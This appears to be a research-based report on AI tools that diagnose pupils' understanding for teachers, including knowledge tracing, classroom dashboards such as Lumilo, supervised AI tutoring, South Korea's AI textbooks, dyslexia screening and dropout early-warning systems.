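| None | 0.40 |
| Right | 0.775 |
| Right, right | 0.945 |
| Right, right, right | 0.99 |
| Right, right, wrong | 0.72 |
| Right, right, wrong, wrong | 0.32 |

Tutoring programs commonly count a skill as mastered at 0.95, which this pupil reaches with three right answers in a row.

That cutoff doesn't carry over to other methods. Many newer systems use neural networks, which estimate the chance that the pupil's next answer will be right. In the worked case, even a pupil who has certainly mastered the skill answers wrongly 10% of the time, so a program that waited for a 95% chance of a right answer would never let her move on.

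Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, compared models on four sets of practice records. In one set, from American middle-school maths, they applied a cutoff of 0.80 to each pupil's sequence of attempts at each skill. 89% of these sequences reached the cutoff under Bayesian knowledge tracing, compared with 11% under a neural network called Deep Knowledge Tracing. A school that changed its software but kept its cutoff could therefore lose most of its "mastered" labels, even though its pupils' knowledge hadn't changed.

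The neural networks predicted answers better. Given one answer that turned out right and one that turned out wrong, Bayesian knowledge tracing gave the right one the higher probability of being correct 57% of the time on the American data. Deep Knowledge Tracing did so 75% of the time, and chance would be 50%. Pradhan and colleagues note that in earlier comparisons the gap narrowed on several datasets once the Bayesian method allowed for forgetting, which the standard version doesn't. The standard version also treats skills as independent, as *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation* (2025) points out. A pupil's success at adding fractions would not change its estimate of whether she can find a common denominator.

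Knowledge tracing would produce a low number for each of the five pupils in the fractions lesson. The teacher would know that they hadn't mastered the skill, but would still have to find out that they were adding the denominators.

### Detecting struggle, guessing and hint abuse

Other programs look for signs of how a pupil is working. *Who to Help?*, by Jin, Borchers and colleagues, applies a set of rules to records from MATHia, a maths tutor that more than 600,000 American pupils use. A pupil counts as idle after two minutes without action, as struggling after three or more failed attempts to master a skill despite help from the software, and as doing well if fewer than 20% of the last ten actions were errors. A fourth label, misuse, covers rapid guessing and the abuse of hints.

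Researchers often call misuse "gaming the system". *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* names two main forms: repeatedly asking for help in quick succession and systematically trying one answer after another. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) turns these into exact rules. A pupil is gaming if she gives a wrong answer in under two seconds or if, on her first attempt, she asks for the last hint, which reveals the answer. She is also gaming if she uses three or more hints within five steps, each in under 30 seconds. According to *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), earlier studies have repeatedly found that pupils who game the system learn less.

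Struggle is harder to define. Some persistence helps people learn, so the detector is meant to catch only the kind that leads nowhere, which researchers call wheel-spinning. The MATHia rule applies after three failed attempts to master a skill. *Simulating Disengaged Students* defines wheel-spinning as more than ten attempts without three right answers in a row, and found none in two of its datasets. *Towards Practical Detection of Unproductive Struggle* (Fancsali, Holstein and colleagues, 2020) criticises the definitions that most of these detectors use. A teacher who sees "struggling" on a screen needs to know roughly how long the software waited before showing it.

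### Language models that read answers and listen to groups

Knowledge tracing needs answers that a program can mark right or wrong, and bug lists need a procedure with steps, so neither works on a pupil's explanation of where rainwater goes. Language models can read such explanations, and *LearnLens*, the dashboard for open-ended answers, uses one in a middle-school unit on rainfall and runoff. Pupils answer questions on an online form, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, summarises what the class understands and lists common misconceptions. The teacher sees the summary and the list alongside the pupils' own words.

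The summaries were mostly accurate, but the model had more trouble with misconceptions. With a simple prompt, it confused the unit with the broader water cycle and suggested that teachers emphasise the water cycle, which wasn't in the curriculum. The developers added the unit's aims, the questions and some sample correct answers to the prompt. They showed the results online after each class, so the tool is more useful for planning the next lesson than for running the current one.

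In an interview, two teachers who had helped design the dashboard read out one of its findings. A pupil had described absorption as involving electrons, and the model suggested that the pupil might be confusing it with chemical reactions or bonding. One teacher objected that the class didn't know about reactions or bonding yet. The other still found the feature "super helpful". Both can be right, because the pupil's answer was worth asking about, but only somebody who knew what the class had studied would notice why the model's explanation was doubtful.

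*The future of AI in the classroom* (Finkelmeyer) describes a University of Wisconsin–Madison project that analyses pupils' conversations during the lesson. In a sixth-grade science class in the town of Arcadia, pupils work in groups of three or four to design a tsunami warning system while a recorder beside each table captures their talk. The software transcribes and summarises the talk in several languages, including English and Spanish. An iPad shows the teacher which groups are discussing the key ideas, who may be struggling and whether everyone is taking part.

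This adds a step that can go wrong, because a model can't correctly summarise speech that the software has misheard. Developers train many speech systems on adult speech, and these systems often mishear children who speak informally and switch between English and Spanish. The team also runs its models on school or university computers to protect the pupils' privacy, and accepts that these models are weaker than the leading commercial ones. Finkelmeyer gives no figures for how often the summaries are right.

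### How accurate the diagnoses are

Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a hard version of the task in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*. They collected 922 online conversations in which a human tutor discussed a maths question with a pupil. Tutors had labelled each pupil's misconception, and the models had to find the tutor's label. There were 546 different labels, most of which appeared only once.

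Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, did poorly when it had to choose from the whole list at once, and a simple keyword-matching program put the correct label first more often. The researchers got better results by splitting the task into three steps. A model first wrote a guess at the misconception, a second program found the labels closest in meaning, and a model then ranked that shortlist. With extra training on the tutors' labels, a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, matched or beat Claude on most measures. Schools can run a model of this size on their own computers. Mitton and colleagues add that models given only pupils' answers to multiple-choice questions often peak at 65% to 70% accuracy when predicting which wrong option a pupil will choose.

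Some of the models' diagnoses that were counted as errors may be correct. One pupil answered that 7² is 14. The tutor labelled this as confusing squaring with doubling, and the model labelled it as multiplying the base by the exponent. Both mistakes give 14, so telling them apart requires another question, such as 7³, where doubling gives 14 again and multiplying by the exponent gives 21.

Another reason the test was too easy is that Mitton and colleagues kept only conversations in which the tutor thought the misconception at least 75% likely. The models therefore never had to recognise a pupil who had merely slipped, and the results don't show how often they would wrongly diagnose a misconception in an ordinary class.

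*What Don't You Understand?* (Parker and Zavala-Cerna, 2026) covers older students, with 3,802 enrolments by medical students in five online courses. The researchers gave language models the courses' quiz questions, answer patterns and lecture transcripts. Subject experts rated the models' identification of misconceptions as excellent. The task was to find mistakes that many students shared, so the models had much more data than one pupil's answers.

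Direct comparisons with teachers are older and have mixed results. Parker and Zavala-Cerna cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 explained why pupils often chose certain wrong answers in American national maths and science tests. Its explanations agreed well with those of experienced science teachers. But *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) cites other research from 2024 in which human tutors were better at identifying and correcting pupils' errors, particularly conceptual ones. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes an earlier benchmark on which models struggled to identify the flawed steps behind wrong answers. Today's models are far stronger than those of 2024, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

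All the favourable results measure agreement with experts, who can also be wrong about a pupil. Brown and VanLehn's old standard is stricter because it requires a diagnosis to predict what the pupil will write next. Researchers could test a language model's diagnosis in the same way whenever it is specific enough to predict an answer.

### What reaches the teacher, and what she decides

Little of this detail appears on the teacher's screen. In *ClassAid*, the system for programming lessons, each student's card shows a score out of five, coloured red if it is below three and green otherwise. The instructor can open a card to read the student's conversation with the AI assistant and the system's analysis of the code. LiveLab, the dashboard for MATHia, shows recent progress and whether each pupil is working or idle.

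The teacher then has to choose whom to visit. Jin and colleagues studied this in 15 classes over a school year, using 1.6 million actions by 358 pupils and the teachers' own records of whom they had helped. In any 15-minute period, the odds that a teacher helped a pupil were about three times as high if the pupil had been idle. Struggle made no detectable difference, but that estimate is very imprecise. Struggling pupils were more likely to ask the software for hints. A teacher can easily see an idle pupil from across a room, but a struggling pupil may look busy. The researchers chose classes whose teachers recorded their help unusually often.

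*Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (Jin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) analysed similar records from 14 classes and found that teachers were more likely to help pupils they had already helped, even after allowing for whether those pupils were currently idle or struggling. Some pupils may need more help, but a teacher can also fall into a habit of visiting the same tables. The paper suggests that dashboards should show which pupils have had few visits.

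They also interviewed nine maths teachers after showing them a video of Lumilo, smart glasses that display these states. The teachers gave the highest priority to idleness and misuse, but they responded differently to signals from several pupils at once. One teacher regroups pupils when she sees idle ones, while another takes many idle signals as evidence that the lesson is at fault and replans it on the spot. A diagnosis of the pupils' error would help teachers decide what to do. If two pupils are adding denominators, the teacher can sit down with them, but if fifteen are, she should probably stop and reteach the topic.

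### What the software can't see

The MATHia rule would label a pupil idle after two minutes without input, whether she is working out a sum on paper, has given up, feels sick or is listening to a friend explain the problem. In Arcadia, the recorders pick up what pupils say but not what they write on their paper worksheets, so a quiet pupil with a good written answer may appear to have contributed nothing.

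Illness or a bad mood can also distort a mastery estimate. Knowledge tracing assumes that each answer depends only on whether the pupil has the skill, so it treats two wrong answers as separate pieces of evidence, even though a headache can cause both. In the worked case, two wrong answers would lower a pupil's estimate from 0.945 to 0.32, though she may know the skill as well as she did the day before.

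Help from outside the program causes the opposite mistake. Three answers copied from a chatbot would raise the software's estimate for a pupil from 0.40 to 0.99. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) suggests looking for sudden jumps in quality or large blocks of pasted text, and having the tutor ask the pupil to explain the reasoning. It concedes that every detection scheme will have weaknesses. For example, a pupil who retypes a chatbot's answer leaves no pasted text to find.

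Teachers walk around the classroom and notice some of what the software misses. The teachers Jin and colleagues interviewed watch for frowns, posture and hesitation. When a pupil slumps, one of them quietly goes over to find out whether the trouble is emotional or the pupil hasn't understood the language.

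## Do pupils learn more when teachers get a live diagnosis?

In the best-known experiment on this question, pupils learned more when their teachers got a live diagnosis. Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University published the experiment in 2018. The diagnosis came through Lumilo, the smart glasses that show a teacher each pupil's state. All the pupils used the same tutoring software and only the teachers' equipment differed, so the experiment tested the effect of informing the teacher rather than that of the software. But it was small and lasted about a week, and few trials since have measured learning.

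### What a teacher sees through the glasses

*Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019) describes how the tool's designers began by asking five maths teachers what superpowers they would want in class. All five wanted to see pupils' thought processes, and they tended to rank this above seeing misconceptions. Being able to tell whether a pupil really knows something, which is roughly what a mastery estimate offers, ranked below most of the other powers. Some teachers said they found mastery percentages harder to act on.

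A teacher wearing the Lumilo glasses sees an icon floating above each pupil's head. A red question mark means that the pupil probably won't master a skill without help from outside the software. Other icons mark pupils who are idle or abusing hints. The teacher can tap the air to open a private screen that lists the skills a pupil is struggling with and shows examples of recent errors. Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, found that these examples were very important to teachers, who often used them to second-guess the software's judgement and look for a deeper cause.

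In one pilot lesson, the glasses flagged a seventh-grader as possibly off task, but the software had no way of finding the reason. The teacher knew the behaviour was out of character, so she asked how the pupil was feeling and learned that the pupil's partner had ended their relationship at the weekend. She offered the pupil a day off from maths.

### The three conditions

Holstein, McLaren and Aleven recruited 343 pupils in 18 classes, taught by eight teachers at four schools. All the teachers had at least five years' experience and had used AI tutors before. The researchers randomly assigned classes to conditions separately for each teacher, which makes it less likely that one condition got the better teachers.

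| Condition | What the teacher could see |
|---|---|
| No glasses | Only what a teacher normally sees while walking around |
| Plain glasses | Any chosen pupil's screen, from across the room |
| Full Lumilo | Pupils' screens, plus the icons, alerts and error examples |

Pupils took a 15-minute test on linear equations, spent two lessons working with a tutoring program called Lynnette, then took another 15-minute test. Of the 343 pupils, 57 missed at least one day and were left out of the analysis, leaving 286.

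Pupils learned more when their teacher had full Lumilo than when the teacher wore the plain glasses or no glasses. Holstein and Aleven show these gains in a chart and give no numerical effect size, but The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, reports that more than half of the gain over teaching without glasses came with the plain glasses, so the live diagnosis added less than half.

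If the trial had only compared classes using full Lumilo with classes using no glasses, the whole gain would have been attributed to the diagnosis. The plain glasses were included to measure the effects of novelty and of pupils' feeling watched, which may have been considerable. Tes' *'Smart' glasses for teachers help pupils learn* reports that pupils were less likely to game the software even when the glasses gave teachers only basic information. Holstein suspects that this effect would fade as the headset became familiar. He advised schools not to use the result as a reason to monitor pupils more, because he didn't want pupils to feel policed.

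The plain glasses weren't a pure placebo, however, because they let teachers look at any pupil's screen from across the room. Some of the gain in that condition may have come from teachers being better informed. The comparison between the two kinds of glasses therefore measures only what the alerts and error screens add for a teacher who can already see everyone's work.

### Who got the teacher's time

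Teachers with full Lumilo spent much more of their time with pupils who had scored low on the first test. Those pupils improved more than similar pupils in the other two conditions, while pupils who had scored high did about as well in all three. In classes without the alerts, pupils who already knew more also gained more from the software, so the gap between stronger and weaker pupils tended to widen. Full Lumilo weakened that pattern and left a smaller gap at the end.

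A likely explanation is that the alerts led teachers to quiet pupils who needed help but hadn't raised their hands. The visits were short, averaging about 24 seconds in the classrooms where Holstein and Aleven tracked them, and often involved little maths. A teacher might ask "So what should you do next?" or tell a pupil to carry on. It is therefore plausible that knowing whom to visit mattered more than knowing what the pupil had misunderstood. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because the teachers who got the alerts also got the error examples.

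Holstein and Aleven call the result human–AI complementarity, using the term loosely to mean that the teacher and the software each contribute something. No class in the experiment used the software without a teacher, so the result shows only augmentation.

The study covered only eighteen classes. Pupils took the second test straight after the lessons, so nobody knows whether the gains lasted. Holstein planned a large national study for April 2020, but postponed it when the pandemic closed schools. IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, is funding Aleven's team to build and pilot a successor, Lumilo 2. The grant record, *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024), lists nearly $2 million in funding until June 2027.

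### Other studies of dashboards

Most teachers with live information get it on an ordinary screen. *Following the Impact Chain of the LA Cockpit* (Karademir, Borgards and colleagues, 2024) compared secondary classes whose teachers had a dashboard with classes whose teachers didn't, covering 16 teachers, 22 classes and 403 pupils. Pupils in the dashboard classes gained significantly more knowledge. The comparison was quasi-experimental, so the two sets of classes may have differed from the start. Teachers also used the dashboard to send 355 written feedback messages, mostly about how pupils were approaching their work. Some of the benefit may have come from this easy way to send feedback rather than from the information about pupils.

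Faber, Feskens and Visscher pooled 14 studies of digital tools that help teachers monitor pupils, a wider category than live alerts. On tests that the researchers hadn't written themselves, the average effect was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Faber and colleagues call this moderate, but it is small by the usual conventions. The effect was larger for reading (0.17) than for maths (0.10), and one group of tools, combined with particular kinds of support, had an effect of 0.25. With so few studies, these differences could easily be due to chance.

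A dashboard can also change which pupils get help, even if test scores stay the same. Jin and colleagues cite classroom research in which dashboards led teachers to spread their feedback more evenly between stronger and weaker pupils. But in their own MATHia records, teachers logged help more often for pupils they had helped before (6.8% of sessions) than for pupils they hadn't (2.6%).

Those records also raise doubts about how long the benefit lasts. Pupils tended to master more new skills in sessions when a teacher helped them, although the correlation was weak (about 0.13). Help in one session didn't predict how many new skills they mastered in the next. This is only weak evidence against helping, since teachers tend to help pupils who are making little progress. The records also include help only if the teacher pressed a button afterwards, which happened in 364 of 9,565 pupil sessions.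 If teachers often forgot, many pupils recorded as unhelped had been helped, which would make a lasting benefit hard to detect.

There is even less evidence on newer tools that use generative AI. In a Stanford University review published in November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched 1,686 papers on AI in education for studies that could establish cause and effect. They found 42 on tools for students and only 12 on tools for educators. Four of the educator studies had been added since their previous review in March, and in one of these, teachers received something like a diagnosis of their pupils.

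In a study by Lim and colleagues (2026), an AI summarised the results of an assignment for the teacher. The summary listed common gaps in learning, pupils who might need support and concepts to review. Pupils whose teachers received the summaries were more likely to start and finish their assignments, but average class scores didn't improve. The extra pupils who finished may have been weaker, which would lower the average even if everyone else had learned a little more. Or the summaries may only have prompted teachers to chase missing work.

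Walker and colleagues also discuss two studies that gave educators advice or materials, with opposite results for the less effective educators. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) tested software that suggests to a human tutor, during an online session, what to say next. Pupils whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master the lesson's topic, and the gain was up to 9 points for pupils of lower-rated tutors. The researchers roughly estimated that the effect on a standardised test after a full year would be tiny, at 0.024 standard deviations. In Türkiye, Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave secondary teachers a general AI assistant, which the teachers used mainly to produce teaching materials that they revised little. Test scores didn't change overall, but they fell among pupils of the weaker teachers, and pupils' motivation fell too. The results may differ because a weak teacher finds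 it easier to use a suggestion about a pupil's current mistake than to judge and adapt a whole worksheet, but the tools and settings differ so much that other explanations are just as possible.

Very few trials have measured whether pupils learn more when their teacher gets a live diagnosis. The results so far suggest a small benefit, but only the Lumilo study separated the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of the equipment.

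Some researchers now want teachers to give the system information as well as receive it. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* describes a planned assistant, with a prototype called Project Keating, that would talk with the teacher and ask for help with its estimates, for instance by asking whether a pupil had been distracted in class. If the teacher has time to answer, this could correct some of the errors in mastery estimates caused by a pupil's headache or bad day.

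### When a tutor checks every message

The software can also send messages to pupils directly, with a human approving each one. The LearnLM team at Google and the British maths platform Eedi tested this in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). LearnLM was a version of Gemini that Google had trained for teaching. The trial ran for seven weeks with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools, and 17 qualified teachers worked as online tutors.

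Pupils received help when they got the first question of a short unit wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a written hint, prepared in advance for the wrong answer they had chosen, and the other 74 to a text chat with a tutor. They also randomly assigned each chat session to have the tutor either write the messages alone or supervise LearnLM, which drafted each message for the tutor to approve, edit or replace before the pupil saw it. The screen looked the same to pupils in both kinds of session.

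Tutors approved 74% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76% counting those in which they changed only a character or two, usually an emoji.

| Share of pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on a second try | 65% | 91% | 93% |
| Any question left in the unit | 87% | 95% | 95% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56% | 61% | 66% |

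Both kinds of chat clearly beat the hint on the first two measures. The last row matters most, because the pupil is working on a new topic without help. There, LearnLM with a tutor was 5.5 percentage points ahead of a tutor alone, but the 95% interval ran from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The researchers put the chance of a real advantage at about 94% and call the advantage clear, which seems too strong for an interval that includes zero. Tutors also said they picked up new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they used these when tutoring alone, the true difference could be somewhat larger.

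Eedi's questions link each wrong option to a known misconception, and the platform passed that misconception to LearnLM along with the pupil's answer, so LearnLM didn't have to make the diagnosis itself. The written hint was also specific to the wrong option, but pupils who got it did far worse on the second try than pupils who could discuss their mistake. A correct diagnosis seems to help much more when a discussion follows it.

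The trial did not measure how the tutors' edits affected learning, because no pupils used LearnLM unsupervised. The reasons for the edits give some idea of what the tutors contributed. About 44% of edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. Another 20% changed the tone. These edits depended on judging the pupil's mood, which tutors could do partly because they had met some of the pupils before, while LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions.

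A high approval rate could also mean either that the drafts were good or that busy tutors approved them without checking carefully. The researchers report only five factual errors and no harmful content, but they describe the tutors' review as covering the messages that tutors had edited or rewritten. If it covered only those messages, the count leaves out any error that a tutor missed and approved, and those errors matter most for judging how well the tutors checked. The researchers could have measured how often tutors missed errors by planting a few wrong drafts, though they would have had to stop those drafts from reaching pupils.

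With LearnLM, one tutor could supervise several chats at once. In a survey, 14 of the 17 tutors chose this as its most useful feature. The trial wasn't set up to measure how many pupils a tutor could handle, or whether the tutor's checking got worse as the number rose.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea tried to give teachers nationwide a live diagnosis of their pupils. World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) quotes the education minister, Lee Ju-ho, promising digital textbooks that would adapt to each pupil's level and pace and give teachers "data-driven insights" for planning lessons. The government also hoped the textbooks would reduce families' dependence on expensive private tutoring schools, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. The government originally planned to make them compulsory from 2025 in subjects such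 as maths, English and computer science.

When South Korea's AI textbooks reached classrooms in March 2025, schools could choose whether to use them, and most didn't. According to education ministry figures reported in The Sun (Malaysia), 1,843 of 6,339 elementary schools (29%) used them for third-grade English, and a similar share used them for maths. Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* describes software glitches, factual errors and pupils who struggled to concentrate on the screens. Teachers reported heavier workloads, although the government had promised lighter ones. The project cost over 1.2 trillion won of public money (about £650 million), and publishers spent another 800 billion won.

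Scroll.in reports that after four months the textbooks lost their official status and became supplementary material, which each school can use or ignore. The change removed the basis for government funding. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* forecast that the share of schools using them would fall to 2% or 3% the following semester and that subscription prices would roughly double.

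This episode doesn't show that the diagnoses were wrong or useless, because schools chose whether to take part and, in many lessons, the software failed before a diagnosis could have helped anyone. It is better evidence about how to introduce such tools. Lumilo's designers ran four rounds of pilots with 14 teachers before their experiment, and changed the glasses based on where the teachers' attention went. Lee Bohm, a Cambridge researcher who once advised Seoul's education office, told the news site Rest of World that the textbooks should have been used for homework and practice first, then in lessons.

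### Tutors that pupils use directly

Three larger trials reported in 2026 gave AI tutors directly to learners, with mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. Stronger pupils gained most, the reverse of the pattern with Lumilo.

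*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found small gains from the practice site Khan Academy in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were similar with and without an AI tutor, which pupils seldom used. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that access to a tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in a comparison between sections of the same course.

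These trials varied whether learners had the software, so they don't test diagnosis for teachers, though they are sometimes cited for or against AI in the classroom generally. If scores rose, the cause could have been better explanations or more practice, and the teacher may have learned nothing new about any student. If scores fell, students may have relied on the tutor instead of thinking for themselves, which a teacher's dashboard wouldn't cause and might reveal.

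Testing whether the diagnosis helps pupils learn requires giving every pupil the same AI tutor but showing the diagnosis to only some teachers. Schools that already use AI tutors could do this fairly cheaply by turning on the full dashboard in half of their classes and giving teachers in the other half a plain view of pupils' screens.

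## Can AI help identify pupils with learning difficulties or at risk of failing?

Schools also use AI to look for problems that last longer than a misunderstanding about fractions. Dyslexia is lifelong, and a pupil who drops out may have been losing interest for years. The software usually gives every pupil a score and flags those at highest risk for an adult to follow up.

### A flag is not a diagnosis

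A screening tool picks out children who may have a difficulty and need a closer look. A diagnosis is a professional's formal conclusion, after standardised tests, that a child has the difficulty. *AI-enabled eye-movement and emerging multimodal frameworks for precision dyslexia screening* (Dutta, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies of eye movements in reading and treats screening software as an addition to a full assessment, not a replacement for one.

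The specialists who make the diagnosis need clear observations from classroom teachers, as the University of Cambridge notes in its account of a trial with trainee teachers. In the United States, a team that includes the child's parents, teachers and specialists decides what special education the child will get and where. Several people must therefore accept a wrong flag before it changes a child's schooling, but this protects the child only if they re-examine the evidence themselves.

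### How screening software works

When people read, their eyes rest on a word for a fraction of a second, jump ahead and sometimes jump back. The eyes of readers with dyslexia tend to rest longer, make shorter jumps and go back more often. An eye tracker records these movements while a child reads a passage. A program trained on other children's recordings then estimates whether the child reads like someone with dyslexia.

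Dutta and colleagues report accuracies of roughly 80% to 95% for most of these programs. In one Swedish study, 185 children aged nine and ten read a short passage silently, and the software separated high-risk from low-risk readers with about 96% accuracy. But the software would probably be less accurate in an ordinary school. Researchers usually train and test it on children from the same small group, and four of the 14 prediction studies in the review used recordings of the same 185 Swedish children. More than half of those children were high-risk readers. In a school where 7% of pupils have dyslexia, more than a third of the pupils it flagged would not have dyslexia, even if the software were equally accurate there.

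Many studies also lack a proper diagnosis to compare the software's output with. Some count a child as dyslexic if the child scores below a cutoff on a reading test. Software trained on these labels learns to predict the test result, but a school could give the child the test instead.

The best way to check the software is to try it on a separate group of children. *INSIGHT*, a Czech system from 2025, turns a child's eye movements into images and classifies them. According to Dutta and colleagues, it was right about 87% of the time on the developers' own pupils and 86% on a separate dataset. The small drop in accuracy is encouraging, but the developers' group had only 35 pupils.

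Other tools screen for dyslexia without an eye tracker. Dytective is an online test of 32 short language games, with six measures of performance on each. Sudha and Murali (2026), in *GRAPHOS re-examined*, used its data on 3,644 people, 392 of them with dyslexia, to train and test models. For pairs of people not in the training data, one with dyslexia and one without, their best models gave the person with dyslexia the higher risk score 89% of the time. *Emerging technologies and neuroscience-based approaches in dyslexia* reports 83% accuracy for DysDiTect, which analyses Chinese handwriting.

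To help identify autism, software can analyse video of where a young child looks, how the child moves and whether the child responds to their name. For ADHD, it can measure how attention and movement change during a long, dull computer task. *Serious gaming and eye-tracking for the screening, monitoring, and diagnosis*, a 2026 review of tools for several such conditions, covers 37 studies, 18 of them on dyslexia.

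Telling dyslexia from inattentive ADHD is harder than noticing that a child is struggling. Dutta and colleagues describe a Portuguese study of 59 children who had dyslexia, the inattentive form of ADHD or neither. A model that combined eye movements with cognitive tests classified about 81% of them correctly. Schools need to make this distinction because a child who loses her place on the page may need help with decoding words or with attention.

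Schools already screen for dyslexia without AI, using questionnaires and reading tests, but the evidence for these is often poor. *A narrative review of school-based screening tools for dyslexia among students* (Bakhti, Fonseka and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 studies, 11 of which reported neither sensitivity nor specificity. A Norwegian test flagged 91% of children with dyslexia, but also 30% of those without it. One Hong Kong checklist flagged 86% of children with dyslexia and 67% of those without it. AI may not need to be very accurate to improve on tools like these, but a fair comparison would require giving both kinds of test to the same children in an ordinary school.

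### False alarms and misses

False alarms take up specialists' time. If 930 pupils without dyslexia take a test with a specificity of 85%, it will wrongly flag about 140 of them. A psychologist who spent half a day on each would spend 70 days on children who don't have dyslexia. A wrongly flagged child may also worry, and teachers may still think of the child as dyslexic after the psychologist has ruled it out.

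An AI tool that misses a pupil's difficulties delays help. Sudha and Murali link unrecognised dyslexia to anxiety, low self-esteem and avoidance of school. A miss could do further harm if it led a teacher to drop a well-founded suspicion.

The right balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on what happens to the children who are flagged. If they get ten minutes of extra reading practice a day, a school can tolerate many false alarms, since the practice will do little harm to a child who didn't need it. It can tolerate very few if a flag is enough to move a child into a special class. Bakhti and colleagues suggest starting with a highly sensitive test and following it with more specific ones. An Italian study in their review screened nearly 10,000 children this way, in three stages, and diagnosed 3.5% of them.

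### Training teachers to spot the signs

AI can also help by teaching people to recognise learning difficulties themselves. Sailer, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive feedback from artificial neural networks facilitates pre-service teachers' diagnostic reasoning*, tested this with 178 trainee teachers in Germany. The trainees judged six simulated pupils, three with reading or spelling difficulties and three with attention disorders. For each pupil, they could read schoolwork, a description of behaviour and a conversation between the teacher and the parents. They then wrote what they thought was wrong and why.

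The researchers randomly assigned trainees to work alone or in pairs and to receive one of two kinds of feedback. Half got an expert's model answer to compare with their own. For the other half, a neural network identified the symptoms, diagnoses and reasoning steps in the trainees' answers. The system then chose from about 40 paragraphs that experts had prepared for each case, such as one pointing out a symptom that the trainee had missed. Afterwards, every trainee judged two new cases alone and without feedback.

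| Result on the two new cases | Model answer | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Key evidence cited, trained alone | 33% | 43% |
| Key evidence cited, trained in pairs | 35% | 45% |
| Correct diagnosis, trained alone | 74% | 80% |
| Correct diagnosis, trained in pairs | 32% | 71% |

The AI feedback raised the trainees' justification scores by about ten percentage points, whether they had trained alone or in pairs. This is useful because teachers have to explain their concerns to specialists. Justification was also the skill that trainees practised most directly with the feedback, since the score counted how many of six key pieces of evidence they mentioned.

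Among trainees who had worked alone, the difference in correct diagnoses was not statistically significant. Among pairs it was large because those who had the model answer scored very low. Sailer and colleagues suggest that comparing their work with an expert's while coordinating with a partner overloaded these trainees. Trainees were also told to justify a diagnosis but not clearly told to state one, so some may have had the right diagnosis in mind and left it out.

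The AI in this trial trained people to assess pupils but gave no advice about real pupils, so the results don't show whether AI advice would help teachers judge their own pupils better. Every trainee got one of two kinds of feedback, so the trial also can't show how much either kind improved on practice alone. The final test took place in the same session, so it couldn't measure lasting effects. Before the system could work, experts had to label the answers of 118 earlier trainees. Today's language models could probably give similar feedback with far less preparation.

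### Drafting the support plan

Once a school decides that a child needs special education, staff have to write a plan, which American schools call an individualized education program. It describes how the child is doing, sets goals and lists the support the school will provide. A language model can turn test results and a teacher's notes into a draft within seconds.

A bad AI-written draft may be hard to spot because it can read as well as a good one. If a child needs two hours of reading support a week and the draft lists 30 minutes, only somebody who knows the child or checks the records will notice. The draft may also include a made-up test score, or a goal that would suit almost any child with the same diagnosis.

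A signature on a special-education plan doesn't show that anyone checked it for these errors, just as the tutors' approval of LearnLM's messages didn't show that they had checked those. The risk is greater with a plan because it is much longer than a chat message and can stay in force for a year. A better test would compare approved plans with the children's records and count the scores, goals and hours of support that the records don't justify.

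### Predicting who will drop out

Early-warning systems estimate which pupils are likely to leave school without graduating. Most use attendance, behaviour and marks, and some add family income or facts about the school. The US Department of Education's *Early warning systems brief* reports that 52% of American high schools had one in 2014–15. They have since spread to other countries. Wadhwani AI's *Fight against school dropouts Gujarat rolls out AI powered early warning system* describes a system covering more than 50,000 schools in Gujarat, India, and UNICEF's *Future ready and resilient* (2026) describes a national one in Malaysia.

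The most thorough study of such a system comes from Wisconsin, which ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The software used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to estimate their chance of graduating from high school on time, then labelled them low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, tracked what happened to about 215,000 pupils.

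| Label in eighth grade | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | about 83% | nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | about 6% | 83% |
| High risk | about 11% | just under 70% |

The labels clearly separated pupils by risk, but most of those labelled high risk graduated on time. Some may have done so because the label brought them help. By these figures, roughly a third of the pupils who didn't graduate on time had been labelled low risk.

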